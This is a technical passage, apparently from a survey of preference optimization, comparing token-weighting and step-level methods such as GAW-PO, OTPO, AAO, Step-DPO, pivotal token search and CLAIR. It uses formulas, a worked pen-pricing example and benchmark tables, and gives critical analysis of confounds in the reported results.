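GAW-PO, a method from Dutulescu and colleagues, bases its token weights on gradient entanglement. It changes only the weights in the rejected response $y^-$, lowering them for tokens whose gradients align with that of $y^+$.

GAW-PO first computes a direction for each preferred response,

$$g^+ = \sum_i \alpha_i\, g^+_i , \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{1}{2(1 - p^+_i)} ,$$

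where $g^+_i$ is the gradient of token $i$'s log-probability and $p^+_i$ is the token's probability. Without the factor $\alpha_i$, the few tokens that surprise the model would dominate the sum, because the logit gradient of a confidently predicted token is close to zero. Averaging these directions over all pairs gives a second direction, $g^+_{\text{global}}$, which represents what preferred responses have in common.

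Each rejected token then gets a score and a weight:

$$s_t = \max\big(\langle g^-_t, g^+ \rangle,\ \langle g^-_t, g^+_{\text{global}} \rangle\big), \qquad w_t = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'} |s_{t'}|}\right) .$$

The maximum in the denominator covers all tokens of the same rejected response. The pair's own direction gave the higher product for 79% of tokens.

Dividing by the largest score keeps the argument of the sigmoid between −1 and 1, so every weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. A token whose gradient is unrelated to both directions gets a weight of 0.5. Even the most conflicting token loses 27% of its penalty, although Dutulescu and colleagues describe conflicting tokens as having weights closer to 1.

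In the earlier worked example, the score separates the wrong token from the suffix tokens. The calculation assumes that only the output layer is trainable, that all hidden embeddings are the same vector of length 1, and that positions don't influence one another. It also omits the global direction. At the diverging position, the product of the two tokens' logit gradients is −0.42, and $\alpha$ is 1. At each suffix position, the product is 0.08, and $\alpha$ is 5 because the model gives the token a probability of 0.9 in the preferred response. The scores are therefore −0.42 for the wrong token and +0.40 for a suffix token, which become weights of 0.73 and 0.28. With these weights and 50 suffix tokens, the log-probability of $y^+$ rises by 0.57 instead of falling by 2.20.

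Prefix tokens tend to get low weights too, because a prefix token's gradient in $y^-$ is also one of the terms in $g^+$, and its product with itself is positive. Between 27% and 73% of the preferred gradient always remains, so GAW-PO includes some supervised training on the shared prefix.

In one published example, the task is to return only a JSON array of drug combinations. The rejected response puts the array in a code block and includes an invented combination made from the names of a gene and a laboratory technique. The opening mark of the code block and the start of the invented entry get high weights, while the drug names copied correctly from the prompt get low weights.

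### The low-rank gradient probe

Computing a separate gradient over seven billion parameters for every rejected token would take far too much computation, so Dutulescu and colleagues measure the gradients on a much smaller set of parameters, called a PiSSA adapter. A singular value decomposition splits each weight matrix into components ordered by size. The adapter holds the 64 largest components of each matrix as a product of two thin matrices, and the rest of the matrix stays frozen. This leaves about 160 million parameters to differentiate and doesn't change the model's output. The adapter is never trained, and the later preference training updates the whole model.

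The method also avoids storing any token's gradient. Forward-mode differentiation computes how every token's log-probability changes as the parameters move in a given direction. One pass along $g^+$ gives the products for all tokens in the rejected response, and a second pass does the same for the global direction.

Computing the weights took about 63 H200 GPU hours, compared with about 40 for one training run, but later runs on the same data can reuse them. The weights describe the model before preference training and stay fixed as the model changes. Dutulescu and colleagues also leave open how closely alignment within the adapter matches alignment over all parameters.

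### What GAW-PO improved

They trained the SFT version of OLMo 3 7B on the roughly 209,000 pairs and tested it on 11 benchmarks, with three runs per method. The table shows the average and six of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | SFT model | DPO | TIS-DPO | GAW-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 | 39.86 | 41.02 | 41.34 | 41.99 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 44.40 | 45.45 | 45.33 | 49.81 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 20.30 | 21.36 | 21.88 | 24.78 |
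| HumanEval+ (programming) | 68.84 | 71.63 | 71.87 | 73.52 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 6.88 | 8.33 | 8.47 | 7.95 |
| Omega 500 (mathematics) | 11.53 | 12.27 | 12.33 | 11.60 |
| GPQA (science) | 31.47 | 33.26 | 34.08 | 29.76 |

GAW-PO had the best score on eight of the 11 benchmarks. It scored lower than DPO on AIME 2025, Omega 500 and GPQA, and on GPQA it also scored lower than the starting model. BBH and LiveCodeBench account for almost three quarters of its average gain over DPO.

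The comparison has a serious confound, because GAW-PO used a learning rate of 0.00001 and DPO used 0.000002. In a second experiment, both methods used the higher rate while $\beta$ varied from 0.2 to 0.002, and they performed similarly at the larger values of $\beta$. The learning rate may therefore explain much of the 0.97-point gain.

DPO did best at a $\beta$ of about 0.02 and lost almost all its performance at 0.002, where GAW-PO reached its best average, 47.82. That average was also higher than DPO's best in the sweep. A small $\beta$ keeps pairs contributing to the gradient for much longer. At $\beta = 0.002$, a pair with a margin of 200 still has a sigmoid weight of 0.40, compared with about two billionths at $\beta = 0.1$. DPO can therefore keep lowering the probability of $y^-$ long after the model separates the pair.

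GAW-PO weakens that push overall as well as redistributing it among tokens. To separate the two effects, Dutulescu and colleagues ran controls at $\beta = 0.002$. One gave every rejected token the average GAW-PO weight of 0.489, and another drew weights at random between 0 and 1. They also tried a variant that groups the preferred gradients into clusters and uses one direction per cluster in place of the global one:

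| Weights on rejected tokens | Average of 11 | HumanEval+ | Average without HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAW-PO | 47.82 | 75.35 | 45.07 |
| GAW-PO with two clusters | 46.60 | 63.01 | 44.96 |
| Uniform, 0.489 | 45.73 | 62.40 | 44.07 |
| Random | 44.46 | 53.88 | 43.51 |

The uniform control is a response-level loss with $d_w/d_l$ of about 2, and it was enough to prevent the collapse. Its average is well above the 41.99 that GAW-PO reached at $\beta = 0.1$. So a smaller $\beta$ and a weaker push on $y^-$ as a whole contributed more than the choice of tokens.

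GAW-PO, which weights tokens by gradient alignment, scored an average of 2.09 points higher than the uniform control, but more than half of that gain came from HumanEval+. On the other ten benchmarks, its average advantage was one point. The two-cluster variant also follows gradient alignment but scored about the same as uniform weights on HumanEval+, so the gain there is sensitive to small changes in the weights and is poor evidence for gradient alignment itself.

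### Whether agreement is signal or noise

Two methods rest on opposite assumptions about the text that both responses share. Li, Yin and colleagues (2025) consider it a source of confusion and reduce its weight in *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* (AAO). Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025) consider it the part most likely to matter and increase its weight in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (OTPO).

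AAO compares each token's input embedding (its vector before the model takes context into account) with those of all tokens in the other response. The token's score $S$ is its highest cosine similarity, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Tokens scoring above an upper threshold get a weight of $(1-S)^2$, those below a lower threshold get $1+S$, and the rest get 1. A token with an exact match therefore drops out of the loss. The printed formula rescales each token by its own highest similarity, which would give every token a score of 1 and a weight of zero. The accompanying text describes rescaling over all token pairs, which avoids the problem.

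Li, Yin and colleagues argue that the gradients of shared tokens nearly cancel and that this slows learning. But terms that cancel have no effect on the update, so removing them can't speed up learning. Any benefit must come from shared tokens whose gradients don't cancel. AAO also ignores context. Dutulescu and colleagues point out that it would treat a wrong "2" in a calculation as shared text if a "2" appears anywhere in the preferred response.

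OTPO starts from the idea that the same answer can be phrased in many ways, so whatever two responses agree on probably bears on the question. In an example from the paper, both responses name Paris as the capital of France, and the rejected one adds that Victor Hugo was born there. OTPO finds a matrix $\Gamma$ that distributes weight over pairs of tokens, one from each response, by minimizing

$$\sum_{i,j} \Gamma_{ij}\,\|h^+_i - h^-_j\| + \text{penalties} .$$

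Here $h^+_i$ and $h^-_j$ are the tokens' last-layer embeddings, which depend on context. One penalty spreads the weight over many pairs, and the other keeps each token's total near 1. A token's weight is the sum of its row or column, so tokens with a close counterpart in the other response get more weight. OTPO then rescales the weights in each response so they add up to the length of the shorter response.

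Each assumption suits a different kind of data. When two chat answers differ by hundreds of edits, the text they share may well be the substance and the rest padding. In a nearly identical pair, the difference is the error, and OTPO moves weight away from it. Suppose that in the example with 50 suffix tokens, the diverging token's weight falls to 0.5 in both responses and the suffix tokens share the weight it loses. The fall in $y^+$ then grows from 2.20 to 2.63. The diverging token may lose less weight in practice, because "Paris" and "Lyon" in the same position probably have fairly similar embeddings.

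More weight on shared text strengthens both the upward push on its probability in $y^+$ and the downward push in $y^-$, so the model doesn't necessarily learn to produce it.

Neither paper tests its method against the other. The nearest comparison is by Lai and colleagues, who ran OTPO on their edited pairs. The table shows the share of answers without sycophancy, as judged by GPT-4.1:

| Model | DPO | OTPO | TD-DPO |
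|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-Chinese-8B | 78.57% | 78.57% | 88.46% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 79.67% | 79.67% | 89.01% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.81% | 90.10% | 92.31% |

Emphasizing agreement brought no gain over DPO on two of the three models. Making the pairs more alike had mixed effects on OTPO. Instructing GPT-4.1 to make minimal edits raised the average similarity of the training pairs from 22% to 37%. On Qwen2.5-7B, OTPO's share of non-sycophantic answers rose from 89.0% to 90.1%, a smaller gain than under DPO or TD-DPO. But its share of repeated sequences rose from 0.59% to 1.93%, while repetition fell slightly under the other two methods.

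However, TD-DPO has the advantage of weighting only one of the two responses, so the version that weights both is a fairer comparison for OTPO. On Qwen2.5-7B, 90.11% of that version's answers were free of sycophancy, the same as OTPO to within rounding, but its answers were shorter and somewhat less repetitive.

On ordinary chat data, both methods beat DPO in their own papers, but perhaps not because of how they treat agreement between the two responses. OTPO raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 48.14% to 53.37%. Li, Huzhang and colleagues reached 52.60% with uniform weights that only equalize the two responses' total weight. Most of the gain therefore came from correcting for length, which does almost nothing for near-identical pairs.

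AAO raised the win rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard from 29.6% to 42.7%. But AAO learns its thresholds with an extra loss that includes the log-probability of $y^+$. As printed, that part of the loss doesn't contain the thresholds, so it would act on the language model directly, as an SFT term does.

Dutulescu and colleagues tested AAO with fixed thresholds, under which this extra loss serves no purpose. AAO averaged 40.52 on their 11 benchmarks, half a point below DPO and 0.82 points below TIS-DPO, although it had beaten TIS-DPO on every benchmark in the original AAO paper.

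## Pairs that contrast a single step of reasoning

Token weighting keeps both solutions in full but reduces the influence of some tokens. A blunter option is to contrast only the step where the solutions diverge. Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) did this for mathematics in *Step-DPO*. They argue that a failed solution usually starts correctly, so rejecting all of it also penalizes the correct steps.

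### From a failed solution to a pair

Suppose a shop sells pens in packs of three for 2 dollars. Ana buys 12 pens and pays with a 20-dollar note, so her change is 12 dollars. A model writes:

- Step 1: 12 pens make 12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs.
- Step 2: The pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars.
- Step 3: The change is 20 − 12 = 8 dollars.

Step-DPO turns this into a pair in three stages:

1. **Error collection.** The model solves problems with known answers in numbered steps, and the procedure keeps the solutions that end in a wrong answer. This one gives 8 instead of 12.
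2. **Step localization.** GPT-4 or a person checks the steps in order until the first error. Here it is Step 2, which multiplies by the pens in a pack instead of the price.
3. **Rectification.** The model receives the problem and Step 1, and writes several continuations. The procedure keeps those that reach the right answer and takes the first new step from one of them, such as "The pens cost 4 × 2 = 8 dollars."

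A continuation can reach the right answer through a wrong step, so GPT-4 or a person may also need to check the preferred steps. If $c$ is the correct opening, $s^+$ the correct next step and $s^-$ the wrong one, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s^+ \mid x, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s^+ \mid x, c)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s^- \mid x, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s^- \mid x, c)}\right) .$$

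Training on about 10,000 such pairs gave these accuracies:

| Starting model | MATH before | MATH after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 54.8% | 55.8% | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| Qwen1.5-32B-SFT | 54.9% | 56.9% | 90.0% | 90.9% |
| Llama-3-70B-SFT | 56.9% | 59.5% | 92.2% | 93.3% |
| Qwen2-72B-SFT | 61.7% | 64.7% | 92.9% | 93.9% |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 69.4% | 70.8% | 92.4% | 94.0% |

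The MATH test has 5,000 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The one-point gain for the smallest model is weak evidence of improvement, but the gains of about three points for the largest SFT models are harder to attribute to chance.

### Moving the shared prefix into the prompt

Step-DPO puts the correct opening steps in the prompt, whereas DPO on complete solutions leaves them in both responses. This difference has no effect on training, because a shared prefix cancels in the margin. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so $\rho_\theta(c\,s \mid x) = \rho_\theta(c \mid x) + \rho_\theta(s \mid x, c)$. For two responses that both begin with $c$, the margin is

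$$\big[\rho_\theta(c \mid x) + \rho_\theta(s^+ \mid x, c)\big] - \big[\rho_\theta(c \mid x) + \rho_\theta(s^- \mid x, c)\big] = \rho_\theta(s^+ \mid x, c) - \rho_\theta(s^- \mid x, c) .$$

The left side is DPO's margin with the prefix in the responses, and the right side is its margin with the prefix in the prompt. They are equal for every value of $\theta$, so the losses and gradients are equal too. The same is true of any loss that depends on the pair only through the margin. The one practical condition is that the model must see the same tokens in the same order, so the prefix has to open the model's own turn. Pasting it into the user's message would change the context.

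Any advantage of Step-DPO over DPO must therefore come from dropping the text after the step or from better pairs. The pairs do differ, because two separately sampled solutions often diverge in their first line, and DPO then lowers the probability of the correct opening steps in the rejected one. Lai and colleagues' objection applies to those pairs, but not to complete solutions that branch from a common opening. *Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes Step-DPO as closer to a method of data construction than to a step-wise loss.

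Lai and colleagues trained Qwen2 models on 5,000 pairs and tested them on MATH. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.0% with DPO and 55.8% with Step-DPO, and the 72-billion-parameter model scored 62.5% and 64.1%. Running DPO on complete solutions that branch at the same step would show how much of the difference comes from leaving out the steps after the branch. With Step-DPO, the smaller model scored 55.1% when GPT-4 wrote the preferred steps, compared with 55.8% when the model sampled them itself.

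The equality fails for SimPO because SimPO divides each response's log-probability by its length. For example, a prefix of 180 tokens might be followed by a preferred step of 20 tokens and a rejected step of 30. If the prefix is part of the responses, each token has a weight of 1/200 in $y^+$ and 1/210 in $y^-$. If it is part of the prompt, the weights are 1/20 and 1/30. Moving the prefix into the prompt thus multiplies the weights by 10 and 7 respectively, so $d_w/d_l$ rises from 1.05 to 1.5.

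It also fails for losses with an SFT term. When the prefix is part of $y^+$, that term includes $-\alpha \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x)$. Moving the prefix into the prompt removes this part, so the model gets no supervised training on the opening steps. Under either loss, switching from complete solutions to step-level pairs changes the training signal as well as the format.

### Cutting off the ending

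Step 3 of the failed solution contains a correct subtraction, 20 − 12 = 8. When DPO trains on complete solutions, it makes that subtraction less likely in its context, and the shared words around it contribute the suffix gradients that can lower the probability of $y^+$. Cutting the ending removes both effects.

Step-level pairs still penalize correct tokens that follow a mistake, though to a lesser extent. Suppose both steps begin with "The pens cost 4 ×", which cancels, and the preferred step continues with "2" while the rejected one continues with "3". Training then makes "12" less likely after "4 × 3 =", although 12 is the right product. If the sampled correction instead starts with "Each pack costs 2 dollars", the steps first differ in wording, before the mistake occurs.

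The most direct evidence on truncation comes from chat data. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, kept only the first part of both responses in each pair and discarded the rest. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on the Skywork preference data, and separate reward models on three datasets. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates for DPO and accuracies on RewardBench for the reward models:

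| Part kept | DPO win rate | Reward model, Skywork | Reward model, UltraFeedback | Reward model, RLHFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24.90% | 75.9% | 73.9% | 66.0% |
| First 50% | 25.19% | 75.9% | 73.3% | 72.2% |
| First 40% | 24.85% | 76.4% | 71.9% | 69.7% |
| First 33% | 23.51% | 70.0% | 70.2% | 62.4% |
| First 25% | 21.13% | 69.9% | 63.6% | 55.6% |

The model started at 21.45%, so DPO achieved its full gain with the first 40% of the text and no gain with the first quarter. The improvement on RLHFlow is less impressive than it looks because it came mostly from the benchmark's reasoning category, where accuracy rose from 59.8% to 83.7% with half the text. Accuracy in the other three categories changed by about 2.5 points or less.

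Qi and colleagues conclude that the preference signal is mostly in the early tokens. They also found that a DPO model's predictions differ most from those of its SFT starting point near the start of a response. But they warn that training on truncated data may improve benchmark scores while moving a model further from what people value.

Their result supports discarding late text, but not cutting at a fixed fraction. Chat responses usually diverge within a few words, so the first half contains the diverging token and a good deal of text after it. If two solutions are identical for the first 60% of their length, keeping only the first half leaves two identical texts and no gradient. For near-identical pairs, the cut has to depend on where the solutions differ, so someone has to find the step that matters.

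### Ways to find the step

Most alternatives to a judge estimate how likely the model is to succeed from each point. Suppose the pen solution gives these rates when the model completes it many times from each prefix:

| Text so far | Completions that reach 12 dollars | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 60% | |
| With Step 1 | 70% | +10 points |
| With the wrong Step 2 | 10% | −60 points |
| With Step 3 | 0% | −10 points |

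The large drop at Step 2 marks the same place that a judge would choose. The methods differ in what they cost and how they go wrong:

| Method | Main cost | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge | One reading of each failed solution by a strong model | Overlooks errors, or ignores valid steps that lead to failure |
| Process reward model | Sampled solutions and one training run, then cheap scoring | Learns from noisy labels and must generalize to new steps |
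| Repeated completions | Several completions from every prefix | Mistakes sampling noise for a change |
| Tree search | A hundred or more simulations per problem | Misjudges branches that it has rarely visited |
| Pivotal token search | Many completions, but from fewer prefixes | Misses changes that offset each other |

A judge can find the first wrong step without sampling, but that step is not always the decisive one. A model may correct the error two lines later, or it may fail because of a step that contains no error. In the pen problem, it may begin by correctly working out that each pen costs two thirds of a dollar, then round to 0.67 and reach the wrong answer, 11.96. Sampling completions from that first step would reveal the risk, but a judge looking for errors would not flag it.

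Repeated completions take a lot of compute because $M$ solutions with $K$ steps each require $MKN$ completions, where $N$ is the number per step. The resulting estimates are also noisy. If the true success rate is one half, four completions give an estimate with a standard error of 25 percentage points, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 35 points. The 60-point drop at Step 2 would probably stand out from this noise, but a 20-point drop would not.

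Xu and colleagues use a process reward model, a second model that scores each step. To label its training data, they sample 32 solutions per problem and label every step 1 if the solution's final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Step 1 of the failed pen solution therefore gets a 0, although it is correct. But if 20 of the 32 solutions begin with this exact step and reach 12 dollars, and the other 12 begin with it and fail, the score that best fits the labels is 20/32, which is an estimate of the step's success rate. This works less well for later steps, because many of them occur only once. Generating the labels took 8.5 hours of A100 GPU time. Adding completions at every step took much more compute and changed the accuracy of answers chosen with the reward model by only about one point.

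Tree search builds many solutions that share their first steps, so it produces step-level pairs directly. In *CPL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) search over the steps of a plan, with the full solution as the last step. Each simulation follows promising branches, adds new steps, and passes the result back up the tree. They ran 200 simulations on each of 5,000 problems, then 100 on each of 15,000, for a total of 2.5 million. Two steps with the same parent form a pair if one has a positive value and the other a negative one. They criticize the alternative of marking the first error because they think it explores too little of the space of possible solutions.

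Their loss also subtracts the difference between the two values from the scaled margin:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\Delta_\theta - (V^+ - V^-)\big) .$$

At the start of training, a pair with values of 0.8 and −0.6 has a sigmoid weight of $\sigma(1.4) = 0.80$, while a pair with nearly equal values has a weight near one half. Steps that matter more therefore get larger updates. The method raised DeepSeekMath-7B-Base's score by 10.5 points on GSM8K and 6.5 on MATH. Those gains include the effect of supervised training on correct solutions found by the search, so they do not show how much the pairs contributed.

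### Pivotal tokens

A step may contain 20 or 30 tokens, and often only one of them decides the outcome. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft language model, describes a search for such tokens. A token is pivotal if it changes the probability of success by at least a chosen threshold. The procedure works by repeated halving:

1. Estimate the success rate before and after a stretch of text by sampling completions and checking their answers.
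2. If the two rates differ by less than the threshold, leave the stretch alone.
3. Otherwise split it in half and test each part, until single tokens remain.

In the pen solution, the search would end at the "3" after "4 ×". The problem and the solution text through "4 ×" become the prompt, "2" becomes $y^+$ and "3" becomes $y^-$. The pair has no prefix or suffix, so the gradient at the logits is $e_a - e_b$. Unlike a Step-DPO pair, this pair does not penalize the correct multiplication 4 × 3 = 12.

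Halving reduces the sampling needed: if a 40-token solution has one pivotal token and the success rate is otherwise flat, the search needs about eight estimates instead of 41. But if the rate climbs from 40% to 80% and falls back to 40% within one stretch, the search skips both changes because the two ends have the same rate. The report acknowledges that the search may miss tokens but says that it finds only pivotal ones. The second claim is true of exact probabilities but not of estimates. To measure a difference with a standard error of five points near a success rate of one half, each estimate needs 200 completions.

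Training on complete solutions can reinforce harmful tokens, as an example in the report shows. GPT-4o started a mathematics problem with a 31% chance of success. The word "negative", with a probability of 0.31, made success likely, and a later "(a", with a probability of 0.12, put the solution at risk again. The solution still ended correctly, so it could serve as $y^+$. DPO would then reinforce the harmful token strongly, because unlikely tokens have large gradients. Many pivotal tokens are not mistakes. In one pair, both tokens open valid ways of clearing fractions from an equation, but the model succeeds more often with one of them.

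Phi-4's first stage of DPO used about 250,000 pairs, nearly all of them from this search. A second stage used about 850,000 ordinary pairs with complete responses. The report tested each stage alone:

| Benchmark | SFT model | Pivotal tokens only | Complete responses only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| GPQA | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 61.9 | 70.0 | 67.2 | 70.4 |
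| DROP (reading) | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 75.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |

Training on pairs of single tokens can improve long solutions, and on MATH it accounts for the entire gain. The comparison doesn't show that these pairs work better than pairs of complete solutions to the same problems, because the two stages also used different prompts and labels. Single-token pairs can still cause likelihood displacement. Razin and colleagues saw "No" lose probability to "Yes" when training on pairs of this form.

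### Using more than the first error

Xu and colleagues object that Step-DPO ignores every step except one. Full-Step-DPO keeps complete solutions and weights each step by its score $r_i$ from the process reward model:

$$\alpha^+_i = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}} , \qquad \alpha^-_i = \frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}} .$$

High-scoring steps get more weight in $y^+$, and low-scoring steps get more in $y^-$. Suppose the three steps of the correct pen solution score 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95, and those of the failed one score 0.7, 0.1 and 0.05. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the value used in the experiments, Step 1 has a weight of 0.31 in $y^+$ and 0.27 in $y^-$. This shared prefix therefore no longer cancels, and training slightly raises its probability. In the failed solution, the mistake in Step 2 has a weight of 0.36 and the valid subtraction in Step 3 has 0.37, so training penalizes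 the subtraction slightly more than the mistake.

The table gives accuracy on MATH:

| Starting model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 24.8% | 28.9% | 30.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | 32.6% | 23.4% | 31.8% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | 51.7% | 51.7% | 52.9% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 53.9% | 20.0% | 54.9% | 55.4% |

This independent evaluation reproduced Step-DPO's one-point gain on Qwen2-7B. On two harder test sets, however, Step-DPO lowered accuracy in five of eight cases, while Full-Step-DPO raised it in seven. Part of Full-Step-DPO's lead may come from the training data, because Xu and colleagues trained Step-DPO for the Mistral and Llama models on its public dataset, whose preferred steps came from other models. On the other two models, Full-Step-DPO's lead on MATH is at most half a point.

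The step scores may also matter less than the table suggests. They lie between 0 and 1, so at $\gamma = 0.5$ the largest weight in a solution is at most 1.65 times the smallest. A bigger change is that the weights in each solution add up to 1, so a ten-step solution gets roughly a tenth of the push it would get under DPO. Xu and colleagues say that the method becomes ordinary DPO as $\gamma$ approaches zero, but the weights still add up to 1 in that case. This scaling could explain much of the contrast with DPO, which lowered Qwen2-7B's score by 34 points. The step scores probably help somewhat, because accuracy on the Mistral model was lower when $\gamma$ was very small or very large.

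Other methods rank failed solutions by partial credit. In *TPO*, Liao, Chu and Wang (2024) train on a ranked list of ten solutions per problem, scored by ChatGPT, most of which branch from a correct solution. They worry that shared steps shrink the margin, so they multiply the contribution of each pair of steps by one plus the cosine similarity of their meanings. As they note, identical opening steps contribute zero, so the factor has no effect on them. It affects only later steps, where it gives more weight to similar pairs. This is useful for contrasting "4 × 2" with "4 × 3", but it gives the same emphasis to two paraphrases of one correct step.

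TPO raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct's average score on four mathematics benchmarks to 54.43%, compared with 50.89% for DPO. Removing the similarity factor lowered the average by 0.43 points, and removing the ranking lowered it by 2.44, so nearly all of the benefit came from the ranked list. The model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 75.00% to 65.85%, below its score after DPO.

In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) give whole solutions graded scores, because otherwise a solution with one arithmetic slip would be rejected just like a hopeless one. They report that adding step-level supervision to their method improves results further, which suggests that the two approaches correct different failures.

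### Branching at a critical step

In *GPO*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025) use four completions per step to find the "critical step", the one that most raises the chance of success. The model then continues from that step, and a successful and an unsuccessful continuation form a pair. In the pen example, the critical step is Step 1, which raises the chance of success by ten points, so the pair branches at Step 2, where the mistake occurs. In a longer solution, the largest rise could come well before the decisive mistake.

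In the algorithm as printed, both responses contain the critical step. The step is part of their shared prefix, so DPO gives it no gradient and trains the model only on what comes after it. The theorem that Yu and colleagues offer in support instead covers pairs in which the step itself differs.

Yu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with five methods, each with and without GPO, and GPO scored higher in all 35 comparisons. With DPO, it raised accuracy on a 500-problem version of MATH from 82.4% to 86.8%, and on GSM8K from 86.05% to 88.48%. The paper describes the results as averages of three runs, but they look like single runs, because every score on the 500-problem test and on the 30-problem AIME tests corresponds to a whole number of correct answers. That would be very unlikely for averages. The gain on AIME 2024, from 20.00% to 26.67%, would then be two more correct answers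 in a single run.

The choice of step seems to matter. With PPO, a reinforcement learning method, branching at the critical step gave 87.9% on MATH. Branching at a random step gave 79.9%, about the same as PPO alone. GPO keeps the full text after the branch, so its gain over DPO can't come from truncation. Preparing the pairs took 1.8 times as long. Accuracy improved with more completions per step until about 12, which is consistent with the size of the sampling error at four completions.

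The same idea extends to agents, models that carry out a task through a series of actions such as searches or commands. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes CausalFlow, which intervenes on individual steps of a failed run to find the ones that caused the failure, then pairs each with a validated correction for preference training. Checking a correction is harder here than in mathematics because the rest of the run depends on how the outside system responds. Testing a new action can require restoring that system to its earlier state and rerunning the later steps.

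## Pairs made by editing one response

Step-level pairs control only the point where the two responses split, and the model writes both continuations. Editing gives tighter control because the editor copies most of one response into the other.

An editor can correct a flawed response, so that the original is $y^-$ and the corrected version is $y^+$, or insert an error into a good response, so that the original is $y^+$ and the damaged version is $y^-$. Both methods keep the prompt, the outline and most of the wording constant. If the model wrote the flawed response, $y^-$ contains a mistake that the model really makes, but the corrected $y^+$ contains words from the editor. When the editor inserts an error instead, $y^+$ can be the model's own text, but the model might never make the mistake in $y^-$.

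The direction of the edit also affects how likelihoods move. In the worked example with 50 suffix tokens, the shared words fit the preferred token better, as they would if someone had inserted an error into finished text. A DPO step lowered the log-probability of $y^+$ by 2.20 and that of $y^-$ by 13.20. If the same two texts came from a correction, the shared words would have been written to follow the wrong token. The labels would then be swapped and the step reversed, so the log-probability of $y^+$ would rise by 13.20 and that of $y^-$ by 2.20. The effect is weaker if the editor also adjusts the later text.

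### Correcting the model's own answers

CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions), the procedure in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, makes preference pairs by correcting responses. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and GPT-4-turbo revised each answer to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging.

The revisions are larger than the name suggests. They average 1,108 character edits, only 12% fewer than the 1,258 between two samples from the same model. In one example, GPT-4-turbo corrects the number of Parisian restaurants in a table from two to three but also adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital.

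For comparison, the researchers also built pairs by having GPT-4-turbo judge two Llama answers, or write $y^+$ from scratch. The table shows the average change in score on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers, over 18 epochs of training:

| Source of the pair | DPO, June version | APO-zero, June version | DPO, August version | SFT on $y^+$ alone, August version |
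|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision (CLAIR) | −1.68 | +2.93 | +2.77 | +0.92 |
| Two Llama answers | +0.56 | +0.02 | +2.71 | +2.55 |
| GPT-4-turbo from scratch | −6.94 | −2.72 | −4.40 | +2.73 |

The same model wrote the revisions and the answers from scratch, but the revisions did much better under both preference losses. Under SFT, the answers from scratch did better. The advantage of a revision therefore comes from its contrast with the original, not from being a better example to imitate. With plain DPO, however, revisions did worse than pairs of judged samples on one version of the benchmark and about the same on the other.

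The clear gain came only with APO-zero, a form of anchored preference optimization with the loss $-\sigma(\beta\rho_\theta(y^+)) + \sigma(\beta\rho_\theta(y^-))$. Its first step has the same direction as DPO's, because the weights on the two responses start out equal. As $y^-$ becomes less likely, its weight shrinks. When $\beta\rho_\theta(y^-)$ reaches −3 and $y^+$ has not moved, $d_w/d_l$ is about 5.5. Like BDPO, APO-zero protects $y^+$ by reducing the weight on $y^-$. Its best checkpoint gained 7.65 points on the June version, but choosing the best of 18 checkpoints by their scores on that same test exaggerates the gain.

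### Inserting errors into correct solutions

In RISE, the method from *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), the model instead starts with its own correct solution and introduces errors by replacing, swapping or deleting about ten tokens in each step. In the pen problem, "4 × 2 = 8 dollars" might become "4 × 2 = 6 dollars". The prompt includes the earlier steps, as in Step-DPO, and the pair ends at the edited step, so no later text has to follow from a wrong number.

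Training combines these edited pairs with ordinary pairs of complete solutions. Because the edited pairs are so similar, RISE adds a small SFT term that is active only while $y^+$ is less likely than under the reference model. The table gives accuracy on MATH:

| Training | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2% | 48.3% |
| Complete solutions only | 58.2% | 49.9% |
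| Edited pairs only | 58.1% | 50.3% |
| Both, without the SFT term | 59.4% | 50.7% |
| Both, with the SFT term (RISE) | 59.9% | 51.0% |

Edited pairs worked about as well as complete solutions, and combining the two worked slightly better than either alone. The SFT term added half a point or less. With Qwen, accuracy fell when each problem had more than one edited pair.

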